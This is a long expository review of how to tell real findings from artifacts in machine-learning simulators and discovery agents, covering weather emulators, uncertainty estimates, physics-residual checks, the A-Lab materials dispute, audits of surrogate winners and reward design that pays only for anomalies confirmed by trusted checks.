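The official versions of Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. With 24-hour steps, forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days but had no butterfly effect. With one-hour steps, small errors grew much more like they do in ICON, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. The one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, so ordinary compounding of errors may explain part of the loss. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not call its error growth a real butterfly effect, partly because the fastest growth did not always occur where it was raining.

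Another of their experiments seemed to break an even more basic limit, the second law of thermodynamics. They trained a network to run the weather backward, and its reconstructions were useful for 6.5 days into the past. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase information about earlier states, and a conventional solver run backward soon becomes unstable. The explanation was again the coarse training data. These data leave out much of the small-scale motion where information disappears, so the network had learned a system that is easier to reverse than the real atmosphere.

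### Does scoring against real weather answer the objection?

Vonich and Hakim agree that GraphCast lacks the rapid early error growth. They found none in their own test with pairs of nearly identical starting states. They reply that most predictability studies compare one simulation with another, whereas their forecasts match the real atmosphere, as recorded in ERA5. If GraphCast can follow real weather for a month without rapid small-scale error growth, perhaps this growth matters less for large patterns than conventional models suggest.

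This is a serious reply because it rules out one kind of artifact. GraphCast reproduced a month of weather that actually happened, whereas the flow in the turbulence emulator that Dai and colleagues studied gained energy in ways that no real fluid would.

But the search also used that real weather to choose the start. In the example with the starting value of 11.1, the forecast is close to the real values on all ten days even though the start is wrong. Comparing a forecast with real data is a strong test only when the optimizer has not already used that data.

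### Separating a bad start from a bad model

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim tested how much the starting state mattered. They kept the ERA5 starting state and fitted a separate correction to GraphCast's parameters for each of 36 forecasts from 2017.

Adjusting the network worked about as well as adjusting the starting data. Over ten days, adjusting only the starting data lowered the squared error by 79 percent, adjusting only the network by 76 percent, and adjusting both by 80 percent. Even a network correction with 1,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 10.8 million in the starting data, lowered the error on day 10 by 71 percent. A correction with about 90,000 numbers lowered it by 86 percent, the same figure as in the original study. An improvement of this size therefore can't show that the starting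 data were wrong, because changing the network produces it too.

They then used Pangu-Weather to check each change during the search. The program kept a change to the starting conditions only if it improved the forecasts of both simulators. If it helped only GraphCast, the program discarded it and changed GraphCast's parameters instead. The table shows the average reduction in typical error size over ten days, for the same pressure-surface height as before.

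| Version of GraphCast's forecast | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather with the same start |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted start, no gate | 79% | 14% |
| Adjusted start, with gate | 31% | 21% |
| Adjusted start and network, with gate | 75% | 21% |

The gate narrowed the gap between the two simulators from 64 percentage points to 10. Most of GraphCast's improvement now came from the correction to the network instead of changes to the starting state, which suggests that the original changes had largely compensated for GraphCast's own errors. The higher figure for Pangu-Weather suggests that the remaining changes are closer to a real correction of the starting state.

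However, without its matching start, the correction to the network improved GraphCast's forecasts by 7 percent on day 1 but made them 9 percent worse on day 5, so it was not a general repair. It may have been fitting the details of one particular forecast. Pangu-Weather was also no longer an independent check, because its performance on the same ten days had been used to choose the start. Vonich and Hakim also note that this check can miss errors that both simulators share.

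They also tried a separate correction to the network for each day of the forecast, which lowered the squared error by 87 percent. The search fitted the weather better as they gave it more freedom, but they could not tell how much of the improvement was real correction and how much was overfitting. They write that this "raises uncertainty about our earlier interpretation" of the 30-day result. The result still shows that GraphCast can follow a month of known weather, but it is now much weaker evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for that long.

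### What would settle the question?

In their first study, Vonich and Hakim suggested trying the adjusted starting states in a conventional physics-based model, but neither study reports such a test. A researcher could run a model such as ICON once from the ERA5 state and once from the adjusted state, then compare both forecasts with the weather that followed. A conventional model does not contain GraphCast's learned errors. It should also differ from the model used to produce ERA5, so that the two do not share faults.

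If the adjusted starting conditions gave a conventional model better forecasts well beyond two weeks in many cases, compensation for GraphCast's errors would be an unlikely explanation. The result would also be direct evidence against the two-week limit, because conventional models do have a butterfly effect.

A failure would be harder to interpret, because the conventional model has its own errors and would have to develop the individual clouds missing from GraphCast's coarse starting state. If Lorenz was right, even a better start would stop helping after about two weeks. The first ten days would therefore be the fairest test of whether the adjusted start is better, while later days would test Lorenz's limit.

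Selz and Craig found that 45-day runs of ICON required too much computation at a grid spacing of 2.5 kilometers, but they could run it at 20 kilometers, where it still showed a butterfly effect.

Researchers could check the adjusted state more directly, without a forecast, by comparing it with measurements from the starting moment that neither ERA5 nor the search had used. If the search improved the starting data, the adjusted state should match those measurements better than ERA5 does. In the simple example, one reliable reading of 10 on the first day would show that 11.1 was wrong, even if the forecast fitted the next ten days well.

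## Can an artifact be recognized from inside the simulator?

Some checks use only the learned simulator, existing data and the known equations, without a solver run or new measurement. They expose many artifacts, but passing them is weak evidence that an unfamiliar prediction is real.

### Agreement among networks

The most common of these checks is ensemble disagreement, and a short identity shows its limit. Let f₁, …, f_M be the predictions of M networks, f̄ their average and y the true value. Then

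(1/M) Σ (f_m − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + (1/M) Σ (f_m − f̄)²

The left side is the networks' average squared error. The middle term is the error they share, which an agent can't calculate without the true value. The last term is their disagreement, which it can calculate from the predictions alone. If the true value is 10 and three networks predict 12.9, 13.0 and 13.1, the average squared error is about 9.007, and disagreement accounts for only 0.007 of it.

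Chavare (2026) found a shared error of this kind in networks that predict how a steel bumper beam crumples (*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*). The ten networks had the same design and 85 training simulations, and differed only in their starting weights and the order of the examples. Their predictions agreed closely, but in one test the true displacement fell inside their two-standard-deviation band only 5 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent for a well-calibrated band.

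Chavare also tried *dropout*, which repeats a prediction, in this case 50 times, while randomly disabling parts of a single network. The resulting bands contained the true displacement at every time step of all five test simulations. However, their widths were a poor guide to the size of the error. The worst-predicted simulation had the widest band, at 15.3 millimeters, but the simulation with the narrowest band, at 12.6 millimeters, also had above-average error.

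More varied networks should share fewer errors, but variety is hard to ensure. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) warns that random starting weights and shuffled data are not always enough to make networks differ. The type of network also matters. In *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026), ensembles of fully connected networks estimated the size of their own errors more reliably than ensembles that evolve a compressed version of the chemical state. Even networks with very different designs can share faults that come from a common dataset, as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather may do.

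Disagreement between networks is still useful as a warning of bad predictions. In *NeuroForge*, Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026) trained five networks to predict airflow around wing cross-sections and tested them on 200 cases. In 89 percent of pairings between a case from the worst-predicted tenth and a case from the rest, the networks disagreed more about the badly predicted one.

### Confidence far from the training data

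Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, compared ensembles and dropout with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training examples. They trained the Gaussian process on the airflow around fastback cars and applied it to notchbacks and estate cars. Its uncertainty rose around the rear, where the shapes differ, and rose most for the estate cars.

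But this method measures the distance between lists of numbers that a neural network calculates from each shape. If an unfamiliar shape gets numbers similar to those of a familiar one, the estimated uncertainty stays low. Ensembles and dropout don't explicitly compare the input with the training data. Tangsali and colleagues caution that none of the three methods is certain to react to an unfamiliar input.

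*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientist systems by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, describes the same problem as a gap in how agents verify their results. A model's confidence score estimates its reliability from how often it was right in similar cases, so the score may be meaningless for a case unlike those. One of the survey's examples is a weather simulator that predicts, with high confidence, a state that violates a conservation law, because nothing in its training enforced that law. The uncertainty penalties used in offline reinforcement learning have the same weakness when they depend on a network's own estimate.

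Ding and colleagues add that the field has no standard protocol for deciding when an agent may accept a simulator's output and when it must run a trusted check. They examined nine systems that run the whole research loop on their own. Only one had an externally validated check inside the loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

### Error bands with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* turns a rough uncertainty estimate into an error band with a known success rate. NeuroForge applies it in three steps. It first takes a set of cases with known answers that the networks did not train on, and calculates for each prediction

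s = |ŷ − y| / σ

where ŷ is the prediction, y the correct value and σ the ensemble's spread. It then finds the number q that is larger than about 90 percent of these scores. Finally, it gives each new prediction the band ŷ ± qσ. For air pressure, q was 2.35, so where the networks' spread is 0.2, the band extends 0.47 in each direction.

Over 20 random splits of the cases into calibration and test sets, the bands for pressure contained the correct value 89.9 percent of the time on average, almost exactly the target. With dropout instead of an ensemble, coverage was also on target, but the spread σ was so close to zero that q had to be about 1.6 billion. The band had nearly the same width everywhere, so its width did not show which predictions were bad.

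The guarantee holds only if the calibration cases and the new cases are *exchangeable*, as when both are drawn at random from the same source. A discovery agent breaks this condition by choosing states for their extreme predictions. If 10% of a million predictions fall outside their bands, a search for anomalies would tend to select those 100,000 errors.

The bands kept their success rate, at 90 to 94 percent, on wings at unfamiliar flow conditions and angles. Jabbary and Ghanavati present this as an observation, not a guarantee, and the cases were not chosen for their extreme predictions.

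### Checking a prediction against the equations

A *physics residual* is what remains when someone puts a prediction into the governing equations. It is unrelated to the residual in the design equation of Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren. For a steady two-dimensional flow with horizontal velocity u and vertical velocity v, conservation of mass requires

∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 0

If the two terms are 2.0 and −1.5 at some point, the residual is 0.5, so the predicted flow creates fluid there. NeuroForge combines this residual with those of the two momentum equations and the boundary conditions. The whole audit takes about a millisecond, whereas the conventional solver took about 25 minutes per case on 16 processor cores.

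Predictions with larger residuals tended to have larger errors. The rank correlation was 0.61 for the strongest network, 0.40 for a weaker one and 0.85 for a third. It was 0.77 on a second dataset of smooth flow around simple shapes. Jabbary and Ghanavati also combined the residual with ensemble disagreement and discarded the most suspicious tenth of the predictions. This achieved 91 percent of the reduction in average error that would have been possible with perfect knowledge of the errors, compared with 67 percent for the residual alone.

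The residual mainly shows which cases are predicted badly, though their summary says it shows where a prediction is wrong. Within a single flow, the rank correlation between residual and error across grid cells was only about 0.2.

NeuroForge also uses the residual to decide whether to accept a correction to a predicted flow. Let N(y) be the size of the residual for flow y, and Δ a correction proposed by another network. The program accepts the correction if

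N(y + sΔ) ≤ N(y) + ε

where s starts at 1 and ε is a small tolerance. If the correction fails, the program halves s and tries again, up to four times. In 600 tests, the rule accepted some version of the correction 99.8 percent of the time, and the full correction about half the time. The accepted corrections reduced the true error in 89 percent of cases, by a median of 5.8 percent.

In the remaining tenth, the rule accepted a correction that did not reduce the error. The rule also can't show whether the original flow was an artifact, because leaving the flow unchanged always satisfies it.

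### What a residual cannot detect

A lower residual does not always mean a smaller error. In one experiment, Jabbary and Ghanavati repeatedly applied a corrector trained on the solver's solutions. After three rounds, the squared error in horizontal velocity fell from 3.92 to 2.29, but the residual rose from 0.11 to 0.54.

Their theorem explains how this can happen. Let u* be the solver's solution, û the prediction and e = û − u* its error. For small errors, the residual R is approximately

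R(û) ≈ R(u*) + Le

where the matrix L describes how the residual responds to small changes in the flow. The theorem concerns cases where R(u*), the *residual floor*, is not zero. Here the grid is too coarse for the thin layer of slow air next to the wing, and the check omits one term of the equations, so even the solver's solution fails it slightly.

Suppose, in a one-dimensional example, that the floor is 0.2 and L is 1. A perfect prediction has a residual of 0.2, while a prediction with an error of −0.2 has a residual of zero. Minimizing the residual would therefore introduce an error. When the error is large, say 5, the floor hardly matters and the residual is a good warning.

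The extreme case is air that moves at a constant speed in a straight line, as if the wing were not there. All its rates of change are zero, so its residual in the flow equations is zero, while the solver's solutions had an average residual of 0.19. In 160 of 200 cases, a trained network's overly smooth prediction had a lower residual than the solver's solution. Adding a penalty for air that slips along the wing's surface did not solve the problem at any weight, because the coarse grid barely represents the layer where the air slows down.

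Some errors do not affect the residual. Pressure enters the equations only through differences, so adding the same amount to the pressure everywhere leaves the residual unchanged. A finer grid would lower the residual's floor but would not reveal this error.

As Sun pointed out, even an exact residual can miss an error, because a prediction can satisfy the equations without following from the given starting state. Suppose the temperature differences along a metal rod halve every minute, so a difference of 10 degrees should be 5 degrees a minute later. A simulator that instead predicts a fall from 12 to 6 degrees satisfies the heat equation exactly but starts from the wrong state. If it outputs only the final 6 degrees, nothing in that output shows the error. Sun also found that, for flow through a porous material, training on residuals worked much less well than training on the solver's answers.

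These results suggest that if an agent looked for anomalies with low residuals, the residual check would remove artifacts that clearly violate the equations, but further optimization would favor those it can't detect. The success rates reported for NeuroForge come from ordinary test cases, so they don't measure this risk.

### Testing a simulator for consistency

*PDECheck* (Shikhman, 2026) describes software that runs a broader set of checks. One of them, *composition*, tests whether predicting two minutes ahead gives the same result as predicting one minute ahead twice. This check is informative only for simulators that accept different time intervals. A simulator with a fixed one-minute step always passes, because it predicts two minutes ahead by predicting one minute ahead twice.

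Other checks test whether energy and mass change as they should, whether density and pressure stay positive, and whether magnetic fields have zero divergence. PDECheck can also compare a simulator with reference solutions where they exist.

Shikhman planted four defects in an exact simulation of a substance that drifts and spreads. The table compares the actual error with two checks that need no reference solution.

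| Defect | Composition error | Mass-balance error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ever changes | 0 | 0 | 7.3% |
| Time runs too fast | 0.44% | 0 | 0.9% |
| The substance spreads at four times the correct rate | 0 | 0 | 5.5% |
| The substance appears from nowhere | 0 | 3.8% | 7.9% |

The first and third defects pass both checks, as well as the energy check, which requires only that energy does not increase. Another check compares rates of change estimated over short and long intervals, and the simulator in which nothing changes gets a perfect score on it. Comparing each simulator's response to a small disturbance with the correct response exposes both defects, but requires a reference solution.

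Training a network to pass a check can make its predictions worse. Shikhman penalized composition errors in a network that predicts how a pattern drifts at constant speed. The penalty lowered the composition error from 0.231 to 0.156 percent but raised the prediction error from 0.227 to 0.260 percent. After four consecutive predictions, the prediction error was 1.03 percent with the penalty and 0.89 percent without it. Shikhman also built pairs of heat simulators that made identical predictions at one chosen time but had composition errors that differed by a factor of about 11.

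Blurring a prediction can have a similar effect. In a simulated magnetized fluid, blurring one network's output raised its error from 28 to 43 percent. Yet the violation of the magnetic-field law fell by about two thirds, and the mass-balance score did not change because blurring preserves total mass. Together with NeuroForge's uniform flow, this suggests that overly smooth predictions score better on some physics checks. In a compressible gas, however, blurring reduced the same type of network's error.

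A check can also fail to distinguish a poor simulator from correct data. Over one-eighth of the magnetized fluid's volume, a network whose predictions were wrong by 24 percent had a mass-balance error of 0.0039. The reference data had an error of 0.0041, because the check only approximates the flow across the boundary.

### When the law itself is in question

PDECheck's users have to declare which laws a system obeys. Whether they can do this safely depends on what they hope to discover. The following argument is derived from what the checks measure, and none of these studies tested it on a discovery agent.

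In a search for unfamiliar behavior under known equations, a state that violates the equations is an artifact by definition, so rejecting it is correct if the threshold allows for the residual floor. An agent can estimate the floor from the solver solutions in its training data. The estimate may be too low for a new flow with finer detail than those solutions, so a strict threshold could reject a real discovery. A state that passes still needs a better check.

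When an agent searches for departures from the equations, real discoveries and artifacts both have nonzero residuals. If an emulator predicts that energy rises by 0.5 units where the law says it stays constant, the residual is 0.5 whether the prediction is right or wrong. Any residual threshold would accept the prediction in both cases or reject it in both, so it can't separate a discovery from an artifact.

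An agent can avoid part of this problem by enforcing only the laws it is not testing. Many flow calculations use a turbulence model, an approximate rule that represents the effect of small eddies as extra viscosity. In NeuroForge's wing data, this rule supplies about 84 percent of the effective viscosity. An agent looking for departures from the rule could not use the momentum residuals as a filter, because they depend on that viscosity. It could still require conservation of mass, which does not involve viscosity.

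Even a secure law can appear to fail when the data are incomplete. Shikhman notes that one of the shallow-water datasets records the water's height but not its momentum, so a poor composition score might reflect the missing information instead of an error in the simulator. Some of the invented worlds in DiscoverPhysics contain invisible particles that pull on the visible ones. The visible particles don't conserve momentum among themselves, so a filter that required them to would reject correct data, including the evidence that the invisible particles exist.

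## How should a candidate discovery be checked against reality, and at what cost?

Materials scientists have already argued publicly over predictions reported as discoveries. In 2023, Google DeepMind announced that a machine-learning search called GNoME had predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals, meaning crystals with low enough energy that they should not break down into other compounds. The standard catalog of known inorganic crystals has about 200,000 entries. *From prediction to realization*, a 2026 review, notes that AI has identified millions of stable structures but that people have made only several hundred.

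### An autonomous laboratory and its critics

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) tried to close this gap with A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders and software interprets the results. Most of the target compounds were stable according to quantum calculations in the Materials Project, a public database, and the rest were very nearly stable. The researchers checked these predictions against a similar database from DeepMind. They reported that A-Lab made 41 of the 58 novel compounds it attempted in 17 days.

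In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the published data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They found at least one error in 35 of the 36 samples classed as full successes, and several in some.

| Error | Samples affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray data very poorly | 18 |
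| The structure fitted to the data is not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already in the catalog | 3 |

The most common error is mistaking a disordered crystal for an ordered one. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two elements share the same positions at random. One target was an ordered oxide of magnesium and nickel, but the measured X-ray pattern lacks the extra peaks that ordering would produce. The spacing of the atoms matches a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms, which belongs to a family of materials that chemists have studied for years. Five other targets were very likely compounds from the 1980s, related to a yellow pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

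The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because its calculations can't represent a fraction of an atom at a position. A known disordered compound can therefore appear there as an ordered one that is missing from the catalog, and a search for stable, uncataloged compounds will tend to select it. Leeman and colleagues noticed similar cases among the few GNoME predictions they looked at.

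A-Lab ran real experiments, but it used machine-learning models and automated curve fitting to interpret the X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues do not consider automated fitting reliable yet. They also object to looking only for evidence that the target is present. Anyone who claims a new compound should show that known compounds, or a mixture of them, can't explain the same data.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied in a 2026 *Author Correction* that the compounds were meant to be new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". After reanalyzing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that the training data had included by mistake. The corrected paper reports 36 successes out of 57 targets, or 63 percent. Its title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the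 accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now refers to "inorganic materials".

The correction withdraws the claim of scientific novelty, but the two groups still disagree about what A-Lab made. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces an ordered or partly disordered version of the target. By that standard, many of the samples in the third row of the table are successes. The standard is a reasonable test of whether a robot can make things, but it can't show that a prediction led to something new. The reanalysis may be the better guide to whether a particular sample contains its target, because Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published figures and do not claim that their own fits are definitive, while reviewers assessed the reanalysis after publication.

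The quantum calculations were sometimes wrong too. Every attempt to make one lanthanum manganese oxide instead produced another, LaMnO₃, which chemists have often made. The calculations wrongly showed LaMnO₃ to be highly unstable, which made the target look stable by comparison.

### Predictions may propose but not certify

Ma and Zhao cite the A-Lab dispute as one reason for their strict rule that only *oracle evaluations* can count toward a conclusion, such as rejecting a candidate, ending the search or reporting a value. An oracle evaluation is a single, resource-intensive check of a candidate by a trusted method, such as an experiment or a reference solver. Surrogate predictions can still play any part in proposing candidates, and a surrogate may even train on its own output.

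Ma and Zhao prove that if a search calculates its confidence intervals from oracle evaluations alone, and there is at least a 95 percent chance that all the intervals are correct, then there is at least a 95 percent chance that every conclusion the search certifies is correct. This holds however bad the surrogate is, though a bad surrogate can waste evaluations.

They also construct a case that shows what can happen without the rule. One candidate is worth 0 and another is worth 1, but the surrogate predicts the reverse. Every round, the search records these predictions as if they were measurements. The averages stay at 1 and 0, while the confidence intervals shrink as the records accumulate. If the interval after k rounds is the average ± 1/√k, then after five rounds the lower bound for the worthless candidate is about 0.55 and the upper bound for the good one is about 0.45, so the search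 certifies the worthless candidate with probability one, without any oracle evaluations.

The same thing happens when a program compares two policies and averages simulated returns with real ones. A discovery agent would make this mistake if it ran an emulator many times and reported a small error bar. The rule allows some uses of predictions in certification if they have been calibrated against oracle evaluations.

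In a test on tuning a machine-learning program, a search using good proposals from a surrogate reached a target quality after 94 oracle evaluations, compared with 204 for random proposals. A surrogate trained only on poor settings did worse than random for most of the search. The search recommended only settings it had evaluated, so the poor proposals slowed it but did not make its reported values false.

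### Auditing the winners

Checking every candidate would take too many evaluations, so researchers usually test a surrogate on a random sample. Let p be the fraction of all candidates that the surrogate overrates by more than some tolerance. If a search draws N candidates at random and takes the one with the highest score, the probability that the winner is badly overrated is at most

1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np

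Suppose the surrogate badly overrates one candidate in 1,000. A random sample of 100 would probably contain none of them, so the surrogate would look safe. But if a search picks the highest-scoring of 100 candidates, the chance that its pick is badly overrated could be as high as 9.5 percent. This is close to the simple upper bound Np, the number of candidates times the error rate, which is 10 percent. With 1,000 candidates, the chance could be as high as 63 percent, and the bound is an uninformative 100 percent. These worst cases occur when the badly overrated candidates outscore all the others, which may well happen because overrating raises a score.

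A *winner audit* imitates the search instead. The auditor repeatedly draws a pool of candidates and evaluates only the one the surrogate ranks highest. Suppose the auditor wants 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of winners from pools of 100 are badly overrated. If neither audit finds any errors, a random audit needs about 30,000 evaluations, because it has to show that p is no more than about 0.0001, while a winner audit needs about 300.

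Random audits can also reject a surrogate that is safe to use. One deliberately cautious surrogate badly overrated 4.8 percent of random candidates, above the 0.01 percent limit, but almost none of the candidates it selected.

Ma and Zhao also compared winner audits with conformal prediction. They used 120 random candidates to set a lower limit for each prediction, which the true value should fall below no more than about 20 percent of the time. New random candidates fell below their limits 12 to 23 percent of the time, as expected, but winners from pools of 100 did so up to 99 percent of the time. A winner audit with the same number of evaluations and the same target had failure rates of 4 to 15 percent in all 16 tests. This supports the concern that an error band calibrated on ordinary cases can fail badly on cases picked by a search.

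Winner audits also predicted how well each surrogate would perform in use. Ma and Zhao audited the 432 surrogates described earlier. In each round, they drew a pool and one extra candidate, then counted how often the extra candidate was clearly better than the surrogate's choice from the pool. The rank correlation between this count and regret was 0.89 to 0.99 across six sets of conditions, and 0.80 to 0.94 with only 120 rounds. The correlation between R² and regret was as low as 0.33. The audit's high correlation is unsurprising, since the audit samples the process it predicts, but R² is the more common test.

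An audit applies only to one surrogate and one way of generating candidates. When Ma and Zhao replaced part of the pool with weaker designs, some audited surrogates began to exceed the 20 percent limit once the mix had changed by about a fifth. Repeating the audits with the new mix solved the problem in all 48 cases. A discovery agent keeps changing what it proposes as it learns, so by this reasoning it would need repeated audits.

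### How many evaluations does an audit save?

Ma and Zhao looked for neural network designs in the top 1 percent. Random search needs about 100 evaluations to find one. When they screened 100 candidates with an audited surrogate and evaluated only the one it ranked highest, they succeeded about a quarter of the time. Each good design therefore took about four evaluations, which is the 25-fold saving reported in their abstract.

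That figure leaves out the 120 evaluations used for the audit and the 200 used to train the surrogate. With these included, the saving is 6-fold for a project that needs 25 designs, 14-fold for 100 and 23-fold for 1,000. The saving is also relative to random search, and could be smaller relative to a smarter search without a surrogate.

How many evaluations a surrogate saves depends on what the search has to prove. Finding one design that meets a standard is much easier than proving that no other design is better. On one tuning task with noisy measurements, a program needed 340 evaluations to recommend a setting, but about 480,000 to certify that a setting's score was within 5 percent of the best, as a share of the full range of scores. If the candidates on a fixed list have no structure in common, each one needs its own evaluation, and no surrogate can reduce that number.

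A discovery agent usually only has to show that the anomalies it reports are real, which is easier than showing that it rarely missed a much larger one. It can tolerate missing some, because a real anomaly is valuable even if a larger one exists. In a simulated search, certifying the value of a surrogate's winners took about 250 evaluations, while certifying that the surrogate seldom passed over a much better candidate took at least 5,990 for the audit alone.

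### Repairing a surrogate during the search

An audit can show that a surrogate's winners are bad, but it does not correct the surrogate. Feng, Torr and Andreis (2026), in *Online Surrogate Repair*, use a small number of oracle evaluations to correct it while an agent continues to search. The method repeats these steps:

1. The agent proposes designs, and the surrogate scores them.
2. The program stores every proposal in an archive.
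3. At evenly spaced points in the search, the program picks the archived design most worth measuring.
4. The oracle evaluates that design, and the program adds the result to the surrogate's data.
5. The agent continues with the corrected surrogate.

The surrogate is a network that takes the measured examples as part of its input, so it can use a new result without retraining.

To choose a design in step 3, the program calculates each one's *expected improvement*

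EI(x) = E[max(y − y_best, 0)]

where y is the uncertain value of design x and y_best is the highest value measured so far. Suppose y_best is 10. If one design is certain to be worth 10.5, its expected improvement is 0.5. If another has a 20 percent chance of being worth 15 and is otherwise worth 8, its expected improvement is 0.2 × 5 = 1. The program measures the second design, although its average value is only 9.4. If the surrogate is wrong about that design, the measurement removes a false peak that might have attracted the agent.

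Feng and colleagues first compared several selection rules on 40 artificial problems, without an agent. They used each rule to choose 32 designs to measure, then searched the corrected surrogate for the design with the best predicted value. They calculated the *maximum regret*, which is the difference in true value between the best known design and the one found by this search, divided by the range of values.

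| Design chosen for measurement | Reduction in maximum regret | Reduction in average prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest optimistic estimate (90th percentile) | 0.424 | −0.0002 |
| Highest expected improvement | 0.409 | 0.0011 |
| Highest predicted value | 0.387 | −0.0017 |
| Widest range of predictions | 0.063 | 0.0046 |
| Random | 0.052 | 0.0045 |

Measuring designs near the apparent optimum corrected the errors that mislead a search, but barely changed the average error. Measuring random designs, or designs with uncertain predictions, lowered the average error but did little to correct the misleading ones. An emulator's developers could therefore lower its test error without removing many of the artifacts that a discovery agent would find.

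In a second experiment, a language-model agent searched 20 artificial problems for 200 rounds each. Its average regret was 0.143 with no repair, 0.098 when all 32 measurements were made before the search, and 0.055 when they were spread through it. An agent that received a true measurement of the design it chose in every round averaged 0.076, though the uncertainty ranges for 0.055 and 0.076 overlap.

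### Savings in materials search

Feng and colleagues also tested online repair on a materials benchmark with 30 chemical systems. Agents searched for 300 rounds, either using repair with 32 oracle evaluations or receiving constant feedback from one evaluation after every round. The agents with constant feedback needed 6 to 10 times as many evaluations to match the number of discoveries made with repair, so repair saved 84 to 90 percent of evaluations. It saved 78 to 82 percent when the goal was to match the quality of the best material found. These figures are lower limits because in some runs the agents with constant feedback never caught up.

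The discovery figures leave out evaluations that the researchers ran on the agent's remaining proposals after the search. That is the only reason the repaired search could make about 54 discoveries using 32 evaluations with one language model. Under Ma and Zhao's rule, 32 evaluations can certify at most 32 discoveries. Confirming every proposal would take most or all of the evaluations that the search saved, although someone could check only the most promising ones. The figures for material quality avoid this problem because they use only results that the oracle returned during the search.

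The "oracle" in this benchmark was a stronger neural network than the one that guided the agent, so a discovery was a new structure that the stronger network predicted to be stable or nearly stable. The experiment shows that repair reduces the computation needed for a search to agree with a better model, but it did not test whether any of the materials exist.

Measuring only the designs with the highest predicted values can take more labels than choosing designs at random. Ma and Zhao compared ways of choosing training data for a surrogate that had to pass a demanding audit of its choices. Choosing the highest predicted values took 1,800 labels, compared with 600 for random choice. It collected many measurements around a few apparent peaks and left other regions unexplored. Expected improvement also beat the highest-prediction rule when Feng and colleagues ran full searches, with a regret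 of 0.055 compared with 0.098, possibly because it takes uncertainty into account.

But when Ma and Zhao inflated some of an accurate surrogate's scores, correcting the highest predictions first let it pass the audit again after 50 to 530 corrections, while 6,400 random corrections were not enough. Measuring the candidates with the highest predicted scores works well for removing false peaks, but it can miss real peaks that the surrogate underrates.

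### Rediscovery as a cheaper test

Another way to test a search, without new experiments, is to check whether it can rediscover what people have already found. *From Phase Prediction to Phase Design* (Peivaste and Belouettar, 2026) did this for alloys of four or more metals. Its classifier, trained on published experiments, correctly predicted the crystal structure of 95 percent of the alloys held back for testing. A language-model agent, random search, and Bayesian optimization (which uses a statistical model of earlier results to choose the next candidate) then looked for alloys that the classifier gave a high probability of having a chosen structure.

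A proposal counted as a rediscovery if the classifier gave it a probability above 0.8 and its calculated properties were close to those of a known alloy from the test set. Each table entry gives the average best probability in a run, then the share of rediscoveries among the top proposals.

| Target structure | Language-model agent | Bayesian optimization | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-centered cubic | 0.998, 38% | 0.997, 0.1% | 0.999, 0% |
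| Body-centered cubic | 0.952, 18% | 1.000, 0% | 0.990, 0% |
| Mixture of the two | 0.906, 38% | 0.953, 0% | 0.591, 0% |

The other two methods matched or beat the agent's scores in most cases but almost never proposed anything close to a known alloy. Random proposals were typically 2.4 to 22.8 times as far from the known alloys as the agent's were, so there was little basis for the classifier's confidence in them.

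Peivaste and Belouettar did not make any of the alloys, and a real but undiscovered alloy would also fail this test, so the distant proposals are not necessarily wrong. The test also favors familiar alloys. When the researchers removed the chemical guidance from the agent's instructions, its rediscovery rate rose for all three structures, mostly because it proposed variations on famous alloys that the language model had already learned.

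Rediscovery is a better test of a search method than of a single finding. If an agent can't find known phenomena that its developers have hidden from it, its claims about new ones deserve less trust. But finding them doesn't show that any new claim is true, especially when they may have appeared in its training data.

### Paying for an anomaly after a check

These results suggest ways to change an anomaly reward so that it stops rewarding artifacts. The rules below are derived from the results, since none of these studies tested such a reward.

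The simplest rule is to give the agent no reward until an oracle evaluation confirms the anomaly. If the oracle is right, the agent gets no reward for artifacts, but it may wait a long time for its first reward. In the earlier example with invented numbers, it would get one reward per 112 checks on average.

The program could reduce the number of checks by letting the agent explore many simulated states and checking only the highest-scoring one in each batch. With batches of 100, this takes one evaluation per 100 states, as in a winner audit. But if artifacts tend to be more extreme than real effects, they will score highest in nearly every batch unless the program also uses each result to repair the emulator.

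Another possibility is to pay at once and take the money back if a check fails. Let s be the payment, q the chance that someone checks the report, r the chance that the effect is real, and c the charge for a failed check. The expected reward is

s − (1 − r)qc

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for each discovery it reports, and the program checks one report in ten. If the program only takes back the 10 when a check exposes an artifact, reporting an artifact still earns 9 on average. To bring that average down to zero, the penalty has to be 100, which is the reward divided by the probability of a check. A report with a 50 percent chance of being real then earns 5 on average. Doubling the penalty to 200 makes a report worthwhile only if the effect is more likely real than not.

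Rare checks with large penalties make learning harder. With a penalty of 100, the agent gains 10 from each of nine artifacts out of ten and loses 90 on the other, so it may need many examples to learn that artifacts bring no net gain. Someone could also check the highest-scoring reports more often, since people are most likely to act on them.

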